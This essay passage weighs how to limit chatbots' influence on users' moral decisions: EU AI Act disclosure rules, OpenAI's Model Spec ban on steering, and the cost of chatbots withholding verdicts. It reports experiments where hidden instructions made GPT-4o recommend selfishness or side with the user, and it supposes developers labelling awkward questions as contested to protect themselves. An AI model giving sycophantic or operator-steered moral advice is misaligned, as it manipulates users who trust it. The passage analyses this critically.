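A separate duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The experiments on AI labels suggest that this will do little to reduce a chatbot's influence on moral judgments, and users would still not know from this disclosure what the AI's operator wants. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the Act's most recent additions, which do not address advice either. They are two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent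 and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material.

Developers' own rules can cover influence that doesn't cause significant harm. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, barred the models from steering users to pursue an agenda of the models' own. It counted selective emphasis and refusing to engage with controversial topics as possible forms of steering. This rule fits the problem of moral advice more closely than the EU's ban does.

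However, written rules do not guarantee behaviour. In experiments by Landes and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, researchers' instructions were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-4o recommend selfishness or side with the user. A business that builds a chatbot on such a model could presumably write similar instructions, and its users would not see them.

### The cost of withholding verdicts

If recommendations are what influence people, chatbots could stop making them on moral questions. Krügel and colleagues see two problems with this. Chatbots may fail to recognise a moral dilemma, and everyday decisions involve so many dilemmas that a chatbot that always declined to advise on them would be "fairly useless".

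Withholding the verdict would also deprive people of good advice. The population formula applies whether the advice is good or bad. If the option the AI favours is better, the 2.4-point change means that 240,000 more people do the right thing. The loss would be greatest for people who have nobody impartial to ask, such as an employee whose friends all work with the colleague in question.

Withholding a recommendation can also influence what people do. An employee who gets no recommendation may well do nothing, because keeping quiet takes no effort. A chatbot that never gives a verdict could therefore have much the same effect as one that tends to recommend inaction.

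Under a more moderate policy, a model would give verdicts where thoughtful people broadly agree, as on forging a signature, and only considerations where they are divided, as on pushing a stranger off a bridge to save others. This would keep much of the useful advice and limit the model's influence on the most contested questions. But the developer would decide which questions are contested, and so would keep some of the power that the policy is meant to remove. A developer that wanted to protect its own interests could classify an awkward question, such as whether to report one's employer, as contested.
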